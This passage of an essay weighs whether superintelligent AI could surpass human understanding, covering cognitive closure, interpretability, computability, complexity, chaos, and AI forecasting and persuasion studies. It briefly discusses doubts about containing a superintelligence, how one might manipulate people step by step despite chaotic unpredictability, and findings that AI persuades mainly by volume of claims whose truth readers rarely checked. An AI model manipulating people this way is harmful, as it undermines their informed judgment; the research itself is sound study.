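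The argument therefore depends on the fifth step, the claim that human software is already of the right kind. Deutsch gives much less support for this step. He supposes that minds jump from a limited ability to explain straight to a universal one, and says he knows of no plausible argument for levels in between. Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a few fixed things, and people like computers, which descend from adding machines but can run any program. If so, rats, monkeys and humans do not form a series that has to continue above us, which would weaken McGinn's argument considerably. But Alan Turing defined computation exactly and described a machine that could do all of it, and nobody has done the same for explanation.

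Carrying out a procedure is also different from understanding it, and neural networks are a real example. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can know every number in a network and every operation it performs, and still not know how it does what it does. In principle, someone could run a language model with pencil and paper. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs around 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one short piece of a word. A person doing one per second without sleep would need over 6,000 years, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that piece rather than another.

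The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and doesn't understand a word. The usual reply is that the man, the book and his notes together understand Chinese. Deutsch could likewise say that a person and her pencil together understand an answer. But the person is then only part of what understands it, which is little help to her if she has to decide whether to trust it.

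A large enough difference in capacity might also amount to a difference in kind. Following an explanation seems to require holding several parts of it in mind together, and people can hold only a few. They get around this by combining many ideas into one. For example, a student who understands derivatives can use the word without thinking through the steps that define it each time. People can follow very long explanations that break up into layers like this, but nobody knows whether all explanations do. Deutsch would reply that future technology can enlarge the mind, though Patel doubts that this will be easy. Even if Deutsch is right, people will have to judge the first superintelligent machines with roughly the brains they have now.

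### Tools and other people

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that "understanding" something can mean either having an accurate theory of it or grasping that theory intuitively.

Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, a four-dimensional version of a cube. A square that slides out of its own plane sweeps out a cube, and a cube that slid in a fourth direction would sweep out a tesseract. The tesseract would have 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It would have 32 edges, 12 from each position and 8 traced by the cube's corners as they moved. Anyone can follow the count, but most people cannot picture the tesseract.

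According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn shows at most that people could never grasp the true theory of consciousness intuitively, and wrongly concludes that they could never have it. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of quantum mechanics, though many of them say it makes no intuitive sense. This argument is a fair reply to the passages they quote from McGinn's later book, in which he describes his head spinning. It works less well against his 1989 paper, which is about how people acquire concepts, not how bewildered they feel.

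The distinction makes some kinds of closure much less alarming. Satellite navigation depends on a theory of curved space-time, and it works even though nobody can picture space-time curving. If people could write down and use a superintelligence's theories, it would hardly matter that they couldn't picture what the theories described.

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure usually concern a single, unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can build an instrument that makes it visible. They can't simulate the climate in their heads, so they use mathematics and computers. Metaphors can also build on one another. Newton explained how a planet orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system. The physicists involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson understand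 it collectively, though no single physicist understands every detail.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet people now understand curved space-time. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, so that each advance would take more effort but progress would never have to stop. That is a plausible reading of the history of science, but if the effort required became great enough, people would still be unable to go further.

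Both sides appeal to the same history. Boudry and colleagues note that a moving Earth once seemed absurd, and people got used to it. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, replies in effect that people can get used to mysteries without the mysteries going away. Chomsky thinks this happened with gravity. Newton found it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, and he never found a mechanism. In a piece on chomsky.info, Chomsky takes this to show that some features of the world are "inconceivable to us" but real. In his view, the sciences then did so well partly because scientists lowered their aims from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. But Einstein's general relativity later removed what had bothered Newton, because in that theory gravity spreads through space-time at a finite speed instead of jumping across a gap. The theory is even harder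 to picture than Newton's, which fits Vlerick and Boudry's distinction well.

Boudry and colleagues want anyone who declares a problem beyond human understanding to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could bring people closer to solving it. Nobody can show this, since nobody knows what future tools will be. That is a good reason to doubt McGinn's certainty that people will never understand consciousness, but Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never understand some parts of reality.

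### Could there be thoughts nobody could translate?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) against the claim that some people or creatures might have concepts so unlike ours that we could translate nothing they said. He argued that to have any reason to think such a creature had concepts, we would have to take some of its noises as expressing beliefs. We would then have to work out what some of those noises meant, mostly by assuming that the creature was right about the things around it. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for calling the noises a language.

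Davidson considers an apparently easy way round this. Suppose we learn to talk to someone from Saturn, who tells us he is translating from Plutonian, a language we cannot understand. Davidson replies that we should then wonder whether we have understood the Saturnian's word for "translating".

Davidson's second argument is about truth. A completely alien set of concepts would have to yield beliefs that are largely true but that we cannot translate. He argued that we cannot understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from saying what it means in words we understand. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Someone who can't supply the words after "if and only if" has not said what it is for the German sentence to be true.

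These arguments count more against the wholly alien minds of science fiction than against step 3. A mind beyond ours could share most of our concepts and have others that we lack. Davidson accepted that translation can fail in places as long as there is enough agreement around them. A language model that discusses cooking in fluent English easily passes his test, but it could still contain xeno-representations, the patterns for which people have no equivalent.

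Nagel completely rejected the argument that an idea makes no sense if we can't translate it into terms we understand. He imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could use the same argument to conclude that general relativity makes no sense, and they would be wrong. Translation may also work much better in one direction than the other. For example, a vet can tell a good deal about what a dog wants even though the dog doesn't understand why it was brought there.

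### Regularities too long to teach

Some truths might be beyond people because there is too much to say. The "cloud laws" that Smith described in Asia Times would be an example. He places them between phenomena that follow simple laws and chaotic ones, and guesses that economics, politics, air turbulence and the behaviour of plasma may contain some. A machine could then control a phenomenon governed by such laws even if nobody could put its principles in a textbook.

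Compression makes this more exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with finding a shorter description that can reproduce the data. A record of a pendulum's positions could fill a notebook, but one equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. Most conceivable data can't be shortened like this. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−9) − 1 strings that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one n-bit string in 500 can have a description that much shorter.

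A cloud law would be a regularity that compresses data a great deal but is still enormous. Suppose a program of ten billion bits can reproduce a trillion bits of measurements. The program is a hundred times shorter than the data, so the pattern is real and a machine could exploit it. If English carries about one bit per character, the program would fill nearly two billion words of prose. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about forty years to finish, and would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. Length is not the only obstacle. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't make it easier to understand.

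Smith's main example, human language, is weaker than it looks. Language models are huge, but they store recipes, football results and much else besides grammar. A long description also doesn't prove that no short one exists. Astronomers used elaborate tables and circles upon circles to predict the motions of the planets before Newton replaced them with a few lines of mathematics. Some cloud laws may also have short descriptions that nobody has found yet. In general, nobody can prove that the shortest known description is the shortest possible, for reasons related to the incompleteness of mathematics.

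People can also learn things that nobody can state. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, having learned it by hearing the friend talk, but almost no one could explain to a stranger how they do it. Chess grandmasters have picked up ideas from the program AlphaZero by studying its moves. So a pattern that can't be stated briefly may still be teachable by example, as long as a human brain can absorb it from the examples that fit into a lifetime.

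In his better argument, Smith says that even a group of researchers with ordinary software can't match a machine here, because each of them has to grasp some part of the pattern and put it into words for the others. This challenges Boudry and colleagues' hopes for shared understanding. Physicists could divide up the search for the Higgs boson because each part made sense on its own, but a pattern spread thinly over millions of measurements might have no such parts. Boudry and colleagues could count the machine as one more tool that extends the mind. That would be reasonable for many purposes, but it wouldn't help people find out whether they should trust the machine.

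### Explanatory optimism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks produce their answers, are in effect assuming that closure is rare. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to state this assumption explicitly. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. Some of the machine's concepts are ones people already share, and people could learn others with effort and good explanations. They call the rest alien concepts, which no one can effectively translate into human terms.

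Under the strong version of their principle of explanatory optimism, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided it belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". Under the weak version, people can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, clear explanations and tools for thinking and remembering. The paper presents the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, but does argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version holds. If the strong version held without restriction, people could in principle learn anything a machine had discovered.

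Because of the proviso about complexity classes, the strength of the principle depends on which systems a class contains. If the class contains only simple systems, the principle is true but not very interesting, and if it contains every possible mind, the principle is roughly Deutsch's claim again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi clearly sympathise with Deutsch, but they treat the universality of human explanation as still undefined and unproved. They hope that someone will define these classes and prove a result like the one Turing proved for computers.

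They are clearer that an explanation of a network must match its intermediate steps as well as its answers. Suppose two pupils say that seven eights are 56, one from memory and the other by adding up eights. Someone who thinks the first pupil is adding will predict her answers correctly until she meets a multiplication she hasn't memorised.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. This makes the word "most" in the weak version a problem. If a model gave a billion responses a day and researchers could explain 99.9% of them, a million a day would remain unexplained. Those might be harmless noise, but they could well be concentrated where the model's abilities most exceed ours, because a model has little use for concepts that people lack when it is doing things that people can already do.

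## What limits bind every mind, however intelligent?

Fodor held that every finite mind, including any machine, must be incapable of some thoughts, but nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't have. Mathematicians and physicists have found limits that are easier to specify and that no amount of intelligence removes. These come from logic, the time long searches take, the energy computing uses, and chaos.

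A limit counts against step 2, the claim that humans are far from the ceiling, only if it is close to human level. The speed of light limits both cyclists and aeroplanes, but aeroplanes are still much faster. It therefore matters how much headroom each limit leaves, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best any mind could reach.

### Questions that no program can settle

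Some programs eventually halt, such as one that counts to ten, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can examine every other program and always give the right answer about whether it halts.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called Oracle. They could then easily write another, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Oracle to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. Contrary runs for ever if Oracle's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. So when Contrary's input is its own text, it runs for ever if Oracle's answer is that it halts, and halts if Oracle's answer is that it doesn't. Oracle is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

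The proof covers any mind whose thinking is a computation, which includes every machine anyone knows how to build. But it only rules out a method that can tell whether any given program halts. Programmers often prove that a particular program halts, and a better mind could do so for many more programs than people can, though it would sometimes have to answer "don't know".

Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a general test for whether a program ever prints the word "attack" would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, you could disable its printing, add a last line that prints "attack", and apply the test to the altered program, which prints the word exactly when the original halts. A similar argument works for the other properties.

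Raye's informal essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* goes too far in concluding that a superintelligence could generally predict another's behavior only by simulating it, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs. An engineer writing lift software can choose a program simple enough to prove safe. It is much less clear that anyone could do this for a superintelligence, and one argument that nobody could be sure of containing one relies on the same family of results.

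Incompleteness is closely related to the halting problem. Mathematicians start from axioms, which they accept without proof, and derive other statements by rules that a computer can check. Suppose some set of axioms proved only truths and could settle, for every program, whether it halts. A computer could then answer any halting question by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found the one it needed. Turing showed that no computer can do this, so some program runs for ever although the axioms cannot prove that it does. Someone could add the missing fact as a new axiom, but the same argument would apply to the longer list. Kurt Gödel had proved a version of this in a different way in 1931. Ganguly (2025) points out in *Dual Computational Horizons* that more computing power does not remove this limit.

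### Busy beavers

A puzzle about very small computers gives some idea of where the limit lies. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. It has a few internal states, and for each combination of state and symbol, a rule sets what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, or makes it halt. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s, not counting machines that never halt.

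The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. There are about 63 trillion machines with five states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove this was the record, someone had to show that every machine still running after that many steps would run for ever. An online group made up largely of amateurs completed the proof in 2024 and verified it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

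The busy beaver number BB(n) is the most steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem for these machines, because any n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop.

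Even the standard axioms of mathematics, the set theory known as ZFC, can't determine some larger values. Researchers have designed a 745-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZFC can't prove that it does, because Gödel showed that axioms like these can't prove their own consistency. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(745), it could also prove that the machine never halts, since one would only have to run the machine for that many steps. So ZFC can't prove the value of BB(745) either.

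People have determined the fifth value of the Busy Beaver function (BB), and the standard axioms of mathematics stop being able to determine its values somewhere between there and the 745th. A superintelligence that got stuck at the seventh would still be well ahead of us, and it might have confirmed the five-state record in less than the 35 years people took. Logic rules out a mind that can answer every question, but it leaves plenty of room for minds to surpass ours, and very little that anyone wants to do depends on BB(745).

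### Searches that take too long

Some problems can be solved by a method that works but would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists therefore study how a method's running time grows with the length of the input. P is the set of yes-or-no questions that a program can decide in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square. NP is the set of questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check within such a time. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two sets are the same, or roughly whether an answer that is easy to check must also be easy to find. Most experts think the sets differ, but nobody has proved it.

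Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long on a mathematical map, and anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. But the proof that no route was shorter came only in May 2004, after a calculation that would have taken one computer about 85 years.

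Another problem, called 3-SAT, involves a row of on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 4 is on or that at least one of switches 7 and 9 is off. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A hundred switches have 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need 40 years, but adding ten switches would bring it back to 40,000. Three hundred switches have about 10^90 settings. A quantum computer would only double the number of switches that could be handled, because the best known general quantum search method takes about the square root of the number of tries.

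So no mind can get far by trying every possibility. The Swedish trip has vastly more possible routes than 300 switches have settings, but people still found the shortest one by ruling out enormous numbers of routes at once. If P and NP are different, no method is fast on every case, though one might be fast on most of the cases people care about. A superintelligence could be much better than us at finding such methods, but nobody knows how much better.

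The limit is also largely a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that a few problems, such as working out who wins from a given chess position on a board of any size, need exponential time. They have proved far less about problems in NP. One measure of a problem's difficulty is the number of logic gates a circuit needs to solve it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier results for general circuits had shown only that this number must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. An OpenAI paper from November 2026 contains a slightly stronger result, which specialists have yet to confirm.

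### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more precise claim about 3-SAT. It holds that the time needed for n switches grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed number ε greater than zero. If ε were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the time. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

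On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it, and Anthropic announced a disproof too. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n grows, the part of the exponent that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. It eventually falls below any fixed ε, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

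*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a puzzle small enough to check by hand. It has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Both rules involve switch 2, so we can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method adds an imaginary dial, T, which gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts, with 3 valid settings for the first and 1 for the second, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so going back to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the right answer, 5. In a large puzzle the curve is more complicated, and most of the difficulty lies in working out its slopes without an exhaustive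 search.

The disproof looks solid, though the independent review had not reached a verdict by early December. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that the proof assistant Lean checked it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the time bound Lean checked is slightly weaker than the one in the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising the review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. All three say their involvement should not be taken as certification.

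In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another disproof. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that their disproof is only 18 pages long and that the main ideas are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. Brunner and colleagues already treat the hypothesis as false, but *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still calls the algorithms "reported". A mistake that invalidates all three disproofs seems unlikely.

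OpenAI's proof has had no practical effect so far. Dias and Lima assumed it was correct and asked how big a puzzle must be before the guaranteed time beats trying every setting. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant C, but if C were 3, the puzzle would need about 10^126 switches. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, they traced the constants through the proof and found that the number of switches and rules must have more than a billion binary digits, so nobody could ever write such a puzzle down. Better algorithms may follow, but this proof doesn't guarantee a speedup for any search that people actually do.

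The disproof doesn't settle P versus NP either. Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, describe the hypothesis as a strengthening of the claim that P and NP differ, so it can be false even if that claim is true. The new running time is slightly below exponential and still far above any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the results that relied on the hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker assumption from 1990. That assumption rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms are far slower than that.

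In November Anthropic and OpenAI also claimed to have proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says people have regarded this question as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It concerns calculations that, in effect, add up a term for every possible route, which a traveller who wants one cheap route doesn't need to do. If the proofs hold, they leave P versus NP open but fit the usual view that some calculations really are hard.

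If P equalled NP and someone found a practical algorithm, finding answers would become nearly as easy as checking them, and most modern encryption would fail. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish, but these rumours are not evidence that anyone has found such an algorithm.

### Energy and heat

Computing also uses energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. After the erasure, the memory cell holds a 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The minimum is

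k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, which gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it has enough energy for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Estimates of how much computing a brain does are far lower, though they vary widely. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities. Most gave between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 suggests that the same energy could support seven million times as much thinking.

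But the division treats each operation as a single bit erasure. An operation in Carlsmith's estimate is something like multiplying two long numbers, and an ordinary circuit erases many bits to do that. If it erases a thousand, the factor falls from seven million to seven thousand. Also using the higher estimate of 10^17 reduces it to 70. Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second can't be used in this calculation because it leaves out the brain's internal work.

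Raye thinks that brains are already close to physical limits, but gives no figures. Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the brain does suggests otherwise, at least for energy, unless the estimate is far too low. A machine could also run on 20 megawatts, a million times the brain's 20 watts, and could in principle avoid much of the energy use that Landauer's limit requires for erasing information by computing in ways that erase very little. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if all its energy went into computing. Nobody knows how to build anything like that, and engineering problems and the cost of electricity will constrain machines long before Landauer's limit does.

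### Chaos and the weather

A mind with unlimited computing power would still have to predict the world from imperfect measurements. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this severely limits how well any mind could do some tasks. A superintelligence couldn't play noughts and crosses better than people do, because people already play it perfectly. In other tasks, it may do little better than people because even the best possible mind would do badly.

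Their main example is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. They say that detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess from past records for the same place. Ganguly gives a general formula for how long a forecast lasts. If errors double every two days, it becomes

days of forecast = 2 × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

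Suppose the starting error is 0.1°C and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. The error can grow 32-fold, which is five doublings. At two days per doubling, the forecast lasts ten days. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise adds about ten doublings, since a thousand is about 2^10, and so extends the forecast by 20 days. A forecast for the same day next year would need measurements more than 10^53 times as precise as the original ones. The random motion of air molecules would make measurements meaningless long before they reached that precision.

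In the real atmosphere, errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a single cloud can double within an hour or so, then spread to a thunderstorm and eventually to the weather of a whole region. Better instruments leave only the smallest errors, which grow fastest, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) would never exceed ten days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made an argument of this kind in 1969, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. A superintelligence might forecast next Tuesday's weather much better than people do, but it would probably extend the range of forecasts by only days.

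Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed, although in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could protect people from manipulation, because even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone whose responses it can't predict. The evidence that chaos makes people this unpredictable is thin. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or quite regularly, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it "seems likely" that chaos makes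 some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, and they call these questions partly unsolved.

Even if they are right, the protection may be weak, because chaos makes a long manipulation much harder to plan in advance than to carry out step by step. A con artist doesn't need to predict what his victim will say, because he can wait for her answer and adjust his story. He can also try a hundred people and continue with the three who believe him.

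### Where the ceiling is low

The limits set by logic and physics are so far above human ability that they hardly matter when comparing people with a machine. Chaos limits detailed long-range forecasts to only slightly better than people can already make. Predictions about people's lives also contain irreducible error, which no intelligence can remove because the available information does not determine the outcome. The complexity of a search allows large improvements over human performance where a problem has some structure to exploit, but almost none where the only method is to try everything.

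People can create problems of that last kind on purpose. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. If a computer at body temperature erased just one bit for each value it tried, trying them all would take more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will emit in its lifetime. If the code has no shortcut, which nobody has proved, a superintelligence could not break it either, though it might persuade the owner to hand over the key.

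## How much better than people can a system become at practical tasks?

A system can't do much better than people at tasks where people are already nearly perfect, such as noughts and crosses, or where even a perfect mind would do badly, such as predicting a coin toss. Extra intelligence helps most in between, in tasks like chess, where better moves exist but people aren't clever enough to find them.

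*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that few practical tasks are like chess. In a passage that Asia Times quotes, it says that many of the tasks people have hopes and fears about contain a lot of irreducible error, and that people already perform close to the limit this error sets. If this is right, step 2 of the argument, that humans are far from the ceiling, is false for much of what matters in practice.

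*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams and have simple software. It makes a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises this second prediction more broadly, saying that a superhuman leap in persuasion is unlikely.

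### Forecasting

Suppose the best available information gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and on average scores

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average. Of that, 0.21 is irreducible, since even a forecast of 70% would average that much. A better mind can remove only the remaining 0.01, which is the square of the forecaster's mistake of 0.1.

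But forecasters see only who won, not the 70%, so they can't tell how much of their error was avoidable. The irreducible error also depends on what information counts as available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. A person could do either, but few would take the trouble. If such information moved the right forecast from 70% to 95%, the irreducible error would fall from 0.21 to under 0.05.

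Experts have underestimated this limit before. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project later competed in a forecasting contest on questions with shorter deadlines, and its best members, whom he called superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Both findings can be true because the contest's questions were easier, but they show that the experts' record was not the limit for political forecasting in general.

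AI systems have roughly caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

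Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better. It also suspects that the AI systems copied market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, matched those prices almost exactly. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was shown, so a program that merely repeated the price would look about as good as a superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis would predict this result, but it may show only that traders had already used whatever information the other forecasters could find.

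Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests that avoid some of these problems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours. But the people who enter the cup may not be the best forecasters in the world, and the questions only cover the next four months.

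In a stricter comparison, Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they led by 20 points. Scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, trailing by 20 points is like giving 41% to something that then happens when your opponent gave it 50%, and trailing by 0.26 is like giving it 49.9%. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot in the latest round.

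The bots have matched the best human forecasters but not surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held, though only just, and *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their essay, already treats the prediction as failed or about to fail. The next few rounds will test it better than the last few did. The bots closed a gap of nearly 20 points in about a year, and if people really are close to the limit, the bots should now level off near them.

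Human performance is changing too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If people and AI systems improve together, we can learn little from a small gap between them about how far either is from the limit.

Machines also seem weaker at conditional questions, which are the ones decision-makers most want answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Specialists consulted for the piece in late 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. But a superforecasters' report can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so many people who could never afford the best human forecasters can now buy forecasts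 that are about as accurate.

### Persuasion

Persuasion turned out to leave more room for improvement over human performance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

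The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the comparison group, the human persuaders moved opinion by these amounts:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
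| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI systems moved it by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately and, after allowing for chance, found no one better than the AI. The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance.

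When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false.

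This looks much more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. The AI made many more arguments than the debaters did in the time available, but nothing suggests that it found any they couldn't have understood or made themselves.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

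Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments also involved paid volunteers typing to strangers, and a friend or a salesman in the room might do better than the debaters did.

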